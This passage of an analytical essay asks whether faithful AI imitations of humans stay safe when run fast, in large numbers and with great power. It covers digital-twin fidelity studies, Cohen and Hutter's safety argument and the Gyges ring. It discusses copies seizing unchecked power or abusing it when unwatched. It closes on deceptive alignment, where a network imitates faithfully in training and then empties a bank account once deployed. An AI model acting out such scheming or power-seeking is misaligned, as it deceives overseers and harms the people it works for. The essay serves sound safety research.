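# Can faithful imitations of humans be trusted with superhuman speed, numbers and power?

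## What a faithful imitation of a human is

Human imitation is a proposed way to build safe artificial intelligence. The builders pick a person and make a system that acts as that person would. If asked to run a laboratory or settle a dispute between two tenants, the system would do roughly what the person would have done. A common alternative is to give an AI system a goal and let it search for ways to achieve that goal, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that such systems would use means nobody foresaw or wanted. Imitation is appealing because humanity has thousands of years of experience with what people do, including what they do badly, and has built courts, elections and audits around it.

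Our familiarity with human behavior may not carry over to the conditions in which people would want to use such a system. Its owners would want to run many copies at once, faster than a person, and give them important decisions. Nobody has observed how a person behaves at a thousand times normal speed or among ten thousand copies of himself.

A faithful imitation is a system that, in any situation, takes each possible action with the same probability as a particular person would. That person is the original, and each running instance of the system is a copy. The definition uses probabilities because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. If the original would sign a doubtful contract one time in five, a copy has a one-in-five chance of signing it.

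The definition is demanding because it covers any situation, including ones the original has never met, such as holding cabinet office or finding out that one is a piece of software. Perhaps no one has ever observed what the original would do in those cases. A situation here means everything the person would perceive and remember, so a copy that knows it is a copy acts as the original would if told, and convinced, that they were a copy.

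### Three ways to build one

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the brain's owner would. A learned imitator is a machine-learning system trained on a record of what a person did until it predicts and reproduces those actions. The easiest kind to make is a language model prompted to act as a named person, usually with a description of that person. The model is the same for everyone, and only the description changes. Researchers and start-ups call the result a "digital twin".

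Imitations of a person differ in what they copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches its target's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different minds are consistent with the same diary.

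Only the brain emulation copies the causes of a person's behavior. For the other two, matching the record does not show that they would match the person in a situation unlike anything in it. Showing that takes separate evidence. An emulation is not automatically faithful either. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against the living brain.

### Training a learned imitator

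The plainest training method is behavior cloning. The builders take a recorded situation, have the system assign a probability to each action the person might have taken, and then look at what the person actually did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to that action, so it is small if the system expected the action and large if the action came as a surprise. Then they adjust the system slightly to shrink the penalty, and repeat this over the whole record. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that this procedure minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

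D = average over s of Σₐ p(a|s) · log[ p(a|s) / q(a|s) ]

Here s is a situation from the record, a is an action, p(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and q(a|s) is the probability that the imitator does. D is zero when p and q are equal in every situation on the record and positive otherwise.

The formula measures how closely an imitator matches the original, not whether its actions are good. Suppose the original is a clerk who accepts a bribe in 2 of every 100 cases where someone offers one. An imitator that also accepts 2 in 100 gets a perfect score of zero for that situation. A more honest imitator that accepts 1 in 1,000 scores about 0.04, which is worse. One that never accepts has an infinite score, because it gives no probability to something the clerk does.

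The score is also limited because it averages only over situations in the record. If the clerk has never been a minister, no s in the data is about being one, so the builders can drive D to zero without learning anything about how the system would behave as a minister. Small errors make this worse in practice, because each one can take the imitator into a situation the person never faced, where it has no examples to follow.

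An imperfect imitator may also act in ways that no person does. Ke and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. If an imitator trained by behavior cloning can only represent a single range of steering angles around one average, it steers down the middle and hits the obstacle, which the driver never did. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that it is unclear what "imitating" should mean for machines that cannot match a person at everything.

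Under stronger assumptions, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper, proves roughly that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person choosing the actions, a similar event is unlikely with the imitator choosing them. The proof requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whichever of the two chose it. So the theorem compares the imitator with the person in the same position, not an imitator in a powerful new position with the person in the old one.

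### How close anyone is

Digital twins are the only one of the three forms that researchers have tested on people in any number, and the tests are recent. The most encouraging is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Because people do not answer a survey the same way twice, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced his or her own answers two weeks later. A score of 1.0 means that the twin predicted the person's answers as well as the person did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the interview twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 0.80 on a personality inventory, and 0.66 on economic games, the measure closest to actual conduct. On the General Social Survey, the score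 rose to 0.86 when the model also had survey answers, while twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.74.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) did something similar with questionnaires, asking over 2,000 people over 500 questions. Its twins were right 71.72% of the time on 17 held-back tasks. That was 87.67% of the people's own consistency, which implies that the people agreed with themselves about 82% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on 500 training samples did slightly worse, at 69.61%, than pasting the answers into the prompt.

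Figures in the high eighties need to be compared with those of a model that knows little or nothing about the person to show how faithful the twins are. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited participants from *Twin-2K-500* back for 19 new preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes and 1,784 different people, and put the same questions to the twins. Their accuracy measure is one minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale. If you answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and your twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each question, they also computed the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do the same.

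| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 of the person's own answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, since a guess on a bounded scale is rarely very far off. The full twins scored 0.002 higher than the demographic ones, a difference that Peng and colleagues could not tell from chance. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but at 0.197 it is still weak. Most of what looks like fidelity to the individual is knowledge about people in general, with some stereotyping by age, income and party. Peng and colleagues also list "hyper-rationality" among the distortions, meaning that the twins reason more tidily than the people they imitate.

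Newer studies have found similar results. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work, built a twin of each, and had the workers and twins judge ideas for new AI products. The twins matched the workers' overall spread of opinion but not the opinions of the individuals they were modeled on. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) explains that a low average error on personality questionnaires can be misleading, because many models stay near the typical score. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

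All of these studies measure survey answers, ratings, stated intentions and behavior in small games, not how people behave in positions of power. A twin's success in predicting your view of hiring algorithms is very little evidence about whether you would falsify accounts if you ran the company and nobody checked them.

Brain emulation is further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete wiring diagrams exist only for small organisms, the roundworm and the fruit fly. For humans, the largest sample mapped at that level of detail is about one cubic millimeter, and 104 of its neurons have been fully checked. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the largest brain map so far in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers a male fruit fly's brain, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and they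 wrote that modeling the 86 billion neurons of the human brain "remains out of reach". According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, the first human brain on a computer is decades away.

Two simulations reported in 2026 show how easily good behavior can be mistaken for a good copy. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats, controlled by a model built from a real fly's wiring. About two weeks after the company announced it, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted a preprint on a project it had started the previous December, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team had attached a simulation of a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk too. In such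 setups, much of the walking can come from the training that connects brain to body. Eon Systems lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger as largely missing from its model, and its head of engineering told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

### What changes when the copies go to work

No one is close to building a faithful imitation of a human, and an imperfect one brings dangers of its own. The case for imitation as a safe design, however, rests on the ideal. If even a perfect copy would be dangerous, better engineering will not make the design safe. The rest of this report therefore concerns perfect copies unless otherwise stated, and the question is what the person being imitated would do in the copy's position.

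That position differs from the original's in three respects.

- **Speed.** Subjective time, meaning time as the copy lives it, equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year holds 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 subjective years.
- **Number of copies.** If each of 10,000 copies has one chance in 10,000 per year of committing some act, the expected number of such acts is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 a year.
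- **Influence.** A mayor's decision reaches a town of 50,000 people, and a head of government's reaches a country of 50 million. That is 50,000,000 / 50,000 = 1,000 times as many people for each decision, good or bad.

A faithful copy given superhuman speed, numbers or power still does what the original would do in each situation, but it faces new situations, and far more of them. Someone also has to decide whom to copy and how many copies to make, so the economics of copyable workers becomes relevant.

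### Three grades of unsafe

"Unsafe" can mean very different things, and an argument that settles one of them may not settle the others. The mildest is ordinary misconduct, where the copy steals, lies to clients, favors its friends or hides a mistake, but employers, police and courts can still find out and stop it. Seizure of unchecked power means that a copy, or a group of copies acting together, gets into a position where nobody can overrule, remove or punish it. Human extinction means that everyone dies, either because of what copies do or because copies that could prevent it let it happen.

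The most direct defense of imitation concerns the gravest of these. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced learned imitator would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They define total control as control "to the point of making everyone defenseless", and point out that no human has ever had it. Some dictators have answered to no one within their own borders, and a copy in such a position would count as having seized unchecked power, though this is well short of total control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is therefore compatible with some copies embezzling, or with a group of them ending up ruling a country in which everybody survives.

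## The argument that a copy is as safe as the person copied

Cohen and Hutter give their argument in two short paragraphs and use most of the remaining pages to answer people who think that imitation learners would probably kill everyone. In steps, it goes like this:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so its behavior will be hard to tell apart from a human's.
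4. A system that gained total control and then allowed extinction would be easy to tell apart from a human, on both counts.
5. Therefore, an advanced imitation learner would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction from that position.

The conclusion covers only one sequence of events, total control followed by extinction. It does not rule out the milder harms of misconduct and seized power, or extinction that requires no control, for instance if a copy working in a biology laboratory released a pathogen.

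Cohen and Hutter also think that anyone who concludes the opposite needs an unusually careful argument, because training pushes the system toward human behavior, which has never ended the species. They rebut six arguments, most of which describe a goal-seeking process that arises inside the imitator and takes over its behavior. None of the six is the simpler objection that an accurate copy might misuse its power because the person would have done so in the same position.

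The philosopher David Chalmers made a looser form of the claim in 2010, about machines that people might build by emulating or enhancing human brains. He expected them to have the same basic values as the people they came from. They would also inherit human imperfections, but he called these "imperfections that we understand well" and thought the risks might be smaller than with other designs.

Chalmers added the qualification that two minds with the same basic values can differ in their other values if their circumstances differ. His example is self-preservation, which might lead emulations to value emulations more than ordinary people do. Suppose a city is short of electricity and has to choose between a hospital and the data center where the copies run. Even a perfect copy might vote for the data center while its original, who cares just as much about staying alive, votes for the hospital.

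### Nobody wanted to, or nobody could

No human has ever controlled all of humanity. This may be because people do not want that much power, or would turn it down on reflection. Or it may be because nobody ever had the means, though plenty of people would have taken the power. A copy that does have the means would leave the power alone if the first explanation is right, but might take it if the second is.

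History cannot tell us which explanation is right. Let w be the share of people who would take total control if it were within their reach, and let k be the number of people who have ever had it within reach. If those people decide independently, the probability that none of them takes it is:

P(nobody takes it) = (1 − w)^k

Suppose ten people had a real chance and 30% of people were takers. The probability that none of the ten took it would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the fact that nobody did would be good evidence that takers are rarer than that. But k, the number of people who had a real chance, is probably zero. No emperor or general has had the armies, communications and administration to make everyone on Earth defenseless. With k = 0, the formula gives 1 for every w below 1, so history would look the same whether nobody was a taker or nearly everybody was.

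One could object that people who badly want power work toward it, so if the wish for total control were common, we would expect to see many people trying to get it. This has some force. However, many rulers did conquer whatever they could reach, and we can't infer much from the fact that they stopped, since a shortage of money or soldiers stops people who would have liked to continue. There may also be many people who would never seek supreme power but would keep it if they were given it, and history has no record of them.

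A better defense is that most people's wants are limited. Few people who come into $10 million stake it all on a small chance of $10 trillion. They buy a house and put the rest in an index fund, because the next million does less for them than the last one did. A faithful imitation of such a person would also stop seeking more once it had enough. I think this is a good reason to expect that most copies would not launch a risky campaign for world domination. It is a weaker guide to what they would do if they could gain power with little risk or effort, because someone who wouldn't gamble a fortune might still refuse to give up one they already had.

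Another defense is that people usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that rose suddenly would be acting unlike a person. But again, the slowness could reflect either what people want or how long it takes one person to win elections, raise money or build an army.

Cohen and Hutter themselves rely on human inability when they answer a different worry, that an imitator writing a story about a superintelligent AI might act the story out. They ask us to imagine typing such a story in an online document while the character's actions are connected to an internet terminal. The character would not take over the real world, because the author does not know how to. This answer is convincing for one author at a keyboard, but it depends on the author's limited ability, and people want large numbers of fast copies in order to do what one person can't. Nearly any design is safe as long as it stays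 weak, so this kind of safety is not a special advantage of imitating humans.

### Would almost nobody accept extinction?

The premise that very few people would accept human extinction is much stronger. Extinction would kill a ruler's own family and friends, and a ruler who enjoys admiration would have nobody left to admire him. Even someone who thinks many people would seize total control can agree that hardly any of those people would want everyone dead.

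If that is right, the conclusion about extinction can survive even if the point about total control fails. Suppose that 1 person in 10 would take total control when it was within reach, and that 1 in 1,000 of those takers would then accept the death of everybody else. The numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works. The chance that a copy of a randomly chosen person would do both, once it had the opportunity, is:

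1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

The chance that it would seize control is still 1 in 10. This may reassure someone who worries mainly about extinction, but it should not reassure someone who worries about tyranny.

Even the claim about extinction has two problems. The first is that some of people's reasons for not causing it depend on having a body. A human ruler who wiped out humanity would die too. A copy does not need food or air, and it could outlast every living person if machines kept its hardware running. It would still remember loving its original's children, which may well be enough to stop it, but its own survival would no longer give it a reason to keep humans alive.

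The other problem is that people may accept a risk of an outcome they don't want. The governments that built large nuclear arsenals did not want a nuclear war, but they accepted some chance of one. A copy with total control could sincerely hope that humanity survives and still approve a project with a 1% chance of ending it, because it thought the project was worth the risk or trusted the wrong adviser. Since Cohen and Hutter include allowing extinction as well as causing it, their argument depends on very few people being reckless in that position, which is a stronger claim than that very few people are murderous.

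### What counts as a good imitation where nobody has been

The premise that an advanced imitator acts like a human is true by definition for the perfect copies considered here. But it is not obvious how we could use it to predict what a copy would do if it had total control.

Cohen and Hutter write that an imitator that took over and allowed extinction would be "easily distinguishable" from a human. That depends on what a human would do in the same position, and nobody has been in that position. A system that takes power is a bad copy only if the person would have refused it. If the person would have taken it, the system that refuses is the less faithful one, just as an imitator that never takes bribes is a worse copy of a clerk who sometimes does. We therefore can't use indistinguishability to show that a faithful copy would refuse power unless we already know that the person would.

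The same goes for their remark that training aims at a "fundamentally existentially safe" target, which is true if people are safe in every position a copy might occupy. The demand for rigor has the same limit. It is reasonable to ask for a careful argument for the claim that an imitator would act as no person ever would. But the claim that a person with unlimited power might abuse it is not surprising in that way, since most constitutions assume it.

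### Dispositions and situations

It helps to separate two things that determine how often somebody does wrong. A person's dispositions are the probabilities of each action in each situation, including situations that the person never meets. How often each situation comes up is a separate matter, and it depends mostly on the person's job, the people around them and luck. The overall chance that a given decision is an abuse of power combines the two:

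P(abuse) = Σₛ f(s) · p(abuse | s)

Here f(s) is the share of the person's decisions made in situation s, and p(abuse | s) is the chance that the person abuses power in that situation. A faithful imitation has the same p(abuse | s) as the original for every s. Fidelity does not determine f(s), which changes when somebody gives the copy a different job.

To see how much this can matter, take a manager who makes 999 decisions in every 1,000 under the eyes of colleagues and auditors, and who abuses power in 1 of every 10,000 of those. In the remaining decision nobody is watching and there is a lot to gain, and there the chance of abuse is 1 in 5. For the manager, we get:

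0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003

This is about 3 abuses in 10,000 decisions, which most employers would regard as an excellent record. Now suppose that a company runs a copy of the manager and lets it make half of its decisions with nobody watching and a lot to gain:

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.1

The copy abuses its power in about 1 decision in 10, over 300 times as often as the manager, even though the two would have the same probability of taking any given action in the same situation. The claim that this copy is as safe as the person is true if it means that both would act the same way in the same situation, but false if it means that the copy will do as little harm as the person has done so far.

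The manager's record would probably not have warned anybody. Only about ten of the 10,000 decisions were unobserved. The manager would have abused power in about two of those, and these are the decisions most likely to be missing from the record because nobody saw them. In situations that no human has met, such as holding total control, nobody knows p(abuse | s), so we can't assume it is zero or small.

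### The shepherd and the ring

Plato described a case like this in the *Republic*. *Why Be Moral?*, a chapter in an open ethics textbook, reprints the story in English. Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, takes a gold ring from a corpse he finds underground. He later discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns the ring inward on his finger. He arranges to go to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

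Suppose someone had made a faithful imitation of Gyges on the morning of the earthquake. The copy would perfectly match the records of his years tending the king's sheep. If it then found the ring, it would kill the king, as Gyges did, and at no point could an observer tell the two apart.

A faithful imitation of Gyges would murder the king as he did, whether the ring revealed his character or changed it. If holding the ring changes Gyges, it changes the imitation in the same way, because a person's situation includes everything they remember living through.

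If being trustworthy means that you would not abuse power in the situation you actually face, watched or not, then Gyges was trustworthy as a shepherd but not in the palace. His neighbors could not have predicted this from how he tended sheep, since another shepherd with an equally clean record might have thrown the ring away. Anyone who chooses a person to copy for a powerful position has the same problem.

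Glaucon, the character who tells the story, uses it to argue more broadly that people behave justly only when they can't get away with doing otherwise. He imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and says that both men would end up doing the same things. He thinks others would publicly praise someone who had the ring and refused to use it, but privately consider him a fool. Socrates disagrees, and much of the rest of the *Republic* is his attempt to show that a just person has good reason to stay just even with the ring.

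Copies are worth worrying about if a fair number of people are like Gyges and are somewhat hard to recognize in advance, even if Glaucon is wrong about everyone else. If Socrates is right about some people, faithful imitations of those people would be safe with the ring. Glaucon and Socrates disagree about p(abuse | s) when s is a situation in which nobody can see you, and making the copy more accurate would not help settle that disagreement.

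### Are people safe to begin with?

Gyges presumably knew that he was doing wrong. A person in a strange position may also do terrible things without knowing that they are wrong, and several AI researchers think this is a serious problem for any plan that relies on human values.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a post on an online forum for AI researchers, Wei Dai notes that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from (distributional shift), and can fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. He worries that even AI systems that are trying to help could give people new powers, or put them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than their moral judgment can adjust.

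The Issawiki page *Human safety problem*, which collects statements of this idea, gives the example of a cleaning robot that was trained in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. It also quotes a description of humans as badly designed AIs that are safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". The tests are the situations of ordinary life, such as dealing with family, work and neighbors.

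In one of Dai's examples, a person playing a game on an extremely powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Most people have no reliable instinct about whether the player may switch the game off, whether it matters if the player saves it first but never intends to restart it, or whether it matters if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe answer, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. A faithful imitation of you would routinely face questions like these, since some would be about itself, and it would be as confused by them as you are.

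Another statement on the same Issawiki page gives a simpler reason people might become dangerous. Human friendliness is largely a way of cooperating with others who have about as much power as you do, so it often breaks down when someone gains much more power. An AI that faithfully imitates typical human friendliness would therefore become unfriendly as it grew powerful, even if nobody manipulated it and it never modified itself.

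These two mechanisms call for different remedies. If people are friendly because it benefits them, a powerful copy that mistreats others does so knowingly, and outside checks are the natural protection. If people's values lead to bad decisions in strange situations, the copy may believe it is acting rightly, and it needs time, advice and perhaps a slower introduction to power. It isn't clear how much human misbehavior comes from each. Neither idea is backed by measurements, and both need evidence about how people change when they gain power.

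### What defenders of imitation can reply

The most detailed exchange on this argument is *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion from 2019. The opening post proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and sound recordings, and logging what they type in response. A system would learn to imitate the household, and developers would then run many copies of it, much faster than people, to stop anybody from building a dangerous AI. The copies might monitor individuals, hack, phish and manage other copies. When asked how many copies would surely be enough, the poster suggested 7 billion, one to watch each person alive.

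A participant called shminux objected that humans are fairly benign when they have little power over others, and predicted that the copies would soon form a clique hostile to actual humans. Dai shared the concern and asked whether some of the copies that manage other copies might develop ambitions to take over the world and shape it to their own ideals.

The author's first reply was to choose the right people. If the household consists of well-adjusted people, he did not think everyone would end up dead, however strange things became for the copies. He proposed asking what the real humans would do if they had to choose the action. This is the right question, but asking it concedes the point about fidelity, because the copies are then exactly as safe as that household would be if it were policing the world. His confidence was also only about survival, and he considered the other worries minor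 compared with the usual catastrophic risks from AI. Somebody who agrees with that ranking could reasonably support his proposal.

He also suggested that the system hand decisions back to the real people when its prediction of what they would do is uncertain. The system keeps a set of possible models of the household, weights each one by how well it has predicted the household so far, and predicts with the weighted average. Before each action, it estimates how much it would learn from seeing the humans choose. If the expected gain is above a small threshold ε, the humans choose. Otherwise, the system acts on its own prediction.

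The expected gain equals the weighted average distance between each model and the combined prediction, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of distance. Since none of these distances can be negative, the term for the true model can't be larger than the whole sum:

w(true) · D(true, combined) ≤ expected gain < ε

Dividing by w(true), the weight on the true model, gives D(true, combined) < ε / w(true). For example, if ε = 0.001 and w(true) = 0.1, then whenever the system acts alone, its prediction is within 0.01 of the real household's behavior.

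This is a clever way to keep a copy faithful in situations that the training data never covered. When something new comes up, it brings in a real person, who lives among other people and answers to the law, but it does not make the household any wiser or more honest. The protection weakens if the copies are very fast. The author accepted that the real humans might have time to review only the last hundred or so actions before deciding, and they might not notice that these actions were part of something they would never have agreed to.

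The author's other main reply was that the people running the system would stay in charge. They would control everything the copies see, could reward them at almost no cost, and could watch them all the time. He said people had already solved the problem of keeping a power structure in place over large numbers of humans, and called the arrangement "a dictator's dream". Dai answered that nobody has found a very robust solution, and that running such a structure could corrupt the values of the humans at the top. I find this objection hard to answer. If the copies are safe because the operators have total surveillance and control over them, then the operators hold the kind of power that could corrupt them.

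There are also reasons to be less pessimistic about human values than Dai is. People's explicit reasoning has worked reasonably well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved, and most people who move from a village to a city of ten million still behave decently. Instinct and reasoning can also check each other. If someone's theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, the feeling that killing is wrong may stop that person from acting on it. Dai accepts this, but instinct and reasoning can also fail together, for example when someone wants to believe that the killing is justified. And the great changes in how humans live mostly took generations, which left time for laws and customs to adapt, whereas a copy might get its new powers in an afternoon.

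Dai's own reply takes his worry more seriously than the others do. An emulation could live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with other emulated people for company, where it would rarely meet anything its original could not handle and nobody powerful could manipulate it. A group of such people might then have the final say over what a more powerful AI does. This changes f(s) and not the person, which is the right part of the formula to change. The difficulty is what to tell the emulated people about their decisions. If they know that their answers will govern the outside world, they hold enormous power, however comfortable their environment is. If they don't know, they are making decisions about billions of people without understanding what is at stake.

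## Does imitating a goal-directed person produce a goal-directed agent?

A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the results it expects. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more information and nobody able to interfere, which researchers call instrumental goals. A planner that pursued these without limit could end up fighting people for control of nearly everything. People are goal-directed too, so a machine that imitates them may also become goal-directed, the property that made other designs look dangerous.

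Suppose Ruth runs a hardware store, and a company trains an imitator on ten years of her emails, orders and accounts. Every October she orders snow shovels because she expects to sell them in December. This is goal-directed, because her order depends on what she expects. If the forecast is for a mild winter, she orders fewer. A machine that ordered 40 shovels every October only because her records show that number would ignore the forecast. But Ruth is goal-directed only some of the time. She still stocks brass hinges that haven't made money in years because her father stocked them, and she goes home at six even though another hour would earn her more.

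### Ruth's goals and the machine's goals

A goal can belong to the person being imitated or to the system that produces the imitation. Ruth wants her store to do well, and a good imitation of her will act as though it wants that too. If she decided to sell the store and retire, a good imitation of her after that decision would start selling it.

A goal that belonged to the imitating system itself would be different from one it copied from Ruth. Suppose part of the system were trying to predict Ruth as accurately as possible and could influence the store. It might prefer a quiet store, since Ruth is easier to predict when she serves three regular customers than when she serves three hundred strangers. It could then drive customers away, even though Ruth would be horrified.

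A faithful imitation of Ruth does what she would do in every situation, including when she has just read about a mild winter. Its orders therefore depend on expected results just as hers do, so it is exactly as goal-directed as she is. A separate goal in its machinery could do no harm, because it could never change what the copy does. But if Ruth would do anything to save her store, so would the copy, and the danger would come from her character.

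So the fear that an imitator will have goals of its own must be about an imperfect imitator, one that matches Ruth's recorded behavior but differs from her in some other situations. The three best-known arguments for this fear differ in where they locate the imperfection.

### Would it learn to plan too well?

David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that training a flexible model to imitate human decisions should produce a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model may become a planner whose aims differ from those of the people it imitates, and it may pursue dangerous instrumental goals.

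In his example, a system imitates a person who plans only so far ahead, but it infers the person's planning process without that limit. Suppose Ruth looks two years ahead and can buy a rival store for $50,000, which would add $400 a month to her profits. Over two years she would gain only 24 × $400 = $9,600, so she declines. The purchase pays for itself after 50,000 / 400 = 125 months, so a version of Ruth with no time limit buys the store, along with anything else that eventually pays for itself.

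Cohen and Hutter state the argument in a stronger form, in four steps:

1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find that the simplest description of some of the human actions it has seen is that they achieve X in the best possible way.
3. In similar circumstances, it will therefore pursue X in the best possible way.
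4. The best possible way usually involves taking control of humanity, so that all available resources can go toward X.

They reject the second and third steps. No human has ever planned like that, in any context. A person who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is still easy to tell apart from one who takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. Even if some of Ruth's decisions happened to be optimal, the imitator has to account for her whole record. A model in which Ruth becomes a perfect planner whenever she orders paint is more complicated than one in which she is always an ordinary person.

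A few observations can outweigh a theory's advantage in simplicity. Suppose the theory that Ruth is a perfect planner starts out 1,000 times as probable as the theory that she plans like a human, because it is simpler. Suppose the human-planner theory gives each decision she makes a probability of 0.5, while the perfect-planner theory gives it 0.01, since a perfect planner would rarely go home at six. Each decision then favors the human-planner theory by a factor of 50. The odds in favor of the perfect-planner theory fall from 1,000 to 20 after one decision, to 0.4 after two, and to about 1 to 300,000 after five.

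When someone put a version of this point to him, Krueger called it a very good argument, though he had not decided how decisive it was. He clarified that he was worried about superhuman planning, which he presumed to be simpler than human planning, and not about an imitator with roughly human planning and slightly wrong aims. His original post had already allowed that the latter's mistakes might be harmless. He pictured a neural network learning in sudden insights, with the exceptions filled in afterwards. It might learn to plan first, and only later learn that Ruth plans over two years, uses rules of thumb and is fond of hinges. He thought the period in between would be dangerous.

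That concession narrows the dispute a lot. During ordinary training, the network only predicts decisions that Ruth has already made, and nobody acts on its predictions. The dangerous period matters if the company stops training too early and gives the half-trained system control of the store's bank account, or if the system can somehow prevent the rest of its training. Careful developers can avoid the first, and the second needs a separate argument.

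Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument about world domination. Their reply is weaker against smaller errors, because evidence rules out a theory only if the theory predicts something different from what happened. If nobody offered Ruth a rival store in those ten years, and she never faced another choice with a long payoff, her record may fit a two-year horizon and a twelve-year horizon equally well. The imitator might then buy the store. That would be a failure of imitation and could cost Ruth $50,000, but it would be far less serious than extinction.

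### Would a planner inside it act for itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for over two decades, made a shorter argument on Twitter in 2023. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it in two steps. First, if an imitator can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, then some part of it can do that reasoning. Second, that part will probably discover that it can best achieve its ends by gaining control over humans, and so it will gain control.

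An imitator that can write the email in which Ruth persuades a wholesaler to cut its price by 8% almost certainly has to work out, in some way, what Ruth wants and how she might get it. This is the first step in the argument that imitating a goal-directed person produces a goal-directed agent.

Cohen and Hutter find two gaps in the second step. One is again the difference between human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy but pretty good, and planning that would use every resource within reach. Predicting Ruth requires human planning, and they think someone would need a further argument to show that the other kind helps predict anything that happens on Earth.

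They consider the other gap more basic. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what each action does, and returns a plan. If the plan is to email three wholesalers and then transfer money, computing it doesn't send any emails or transfer any money. Something else has to carry out the plan, and the argument includes no reason to think any part of the imitator would do so.

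They consider one exception, a routine whose available actions are writing values into the computer's own memory. Such a routine would carry out its plan just by returning it. But the imitator has its routine only because it helps predict Ruth, who does not plan by writing to memory addresses.

This reply works against a planner that pursues its own goals, but not against one that pursues Ruth's. A company that uses the imitator will connect it to email and a bank account, because it would be useless otherwise, and its plans will then be carried out. Those plans serve Ruth's goals, as well as the imitator has learned them. If Ruth would cheat a supplier who could never find out, the imitator will probably do the same, even if no part of it has goals of its own.

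In 2008, Yudkowsky had made a more direct case that the prediction system itself would have a goal. He argued that very good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, and that those choices must aim at accuracy. A part of the system that made them could notice that it would predict better with all of the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs a theory of what its choices do. In the simple theory, they affect only the current calculation. In the complicated theory, they also affect the outside world through a computer on Earth, for example by making the hardware misbehave. Both theories fit everything the part has seen until its choices first affect the outside world, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to settle on the simple one, which gives it no reason to try to affect that world. This argument is reasonable for a system that only predicts, but it gets weaker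 once somebody lets the system see what happens in the store after it acts.

### Could it pretend to imitate?

Ruth's record is evidence against a planner that behaves differently from Ruth, but not against one that behaves like her on purpose. This is the idea behind deceptive alignment, where a system acts as its developers want during training so that it can pursue something else later. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation.

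A neural network is a program with a huge number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Training shifts them slightly after each example so that the network predicts Ruth better. One network that does well simulates Ruth. Another contains an agent with its own goal. The agent understands that it is in training and that a wrong prediction would change its parameters, so it predicts Ruth accurately across ten years of records. When the company connects it to the bank account, it empties the account. Both networks make the same predictions on every record, so the company can't tell them apart by their training scores.

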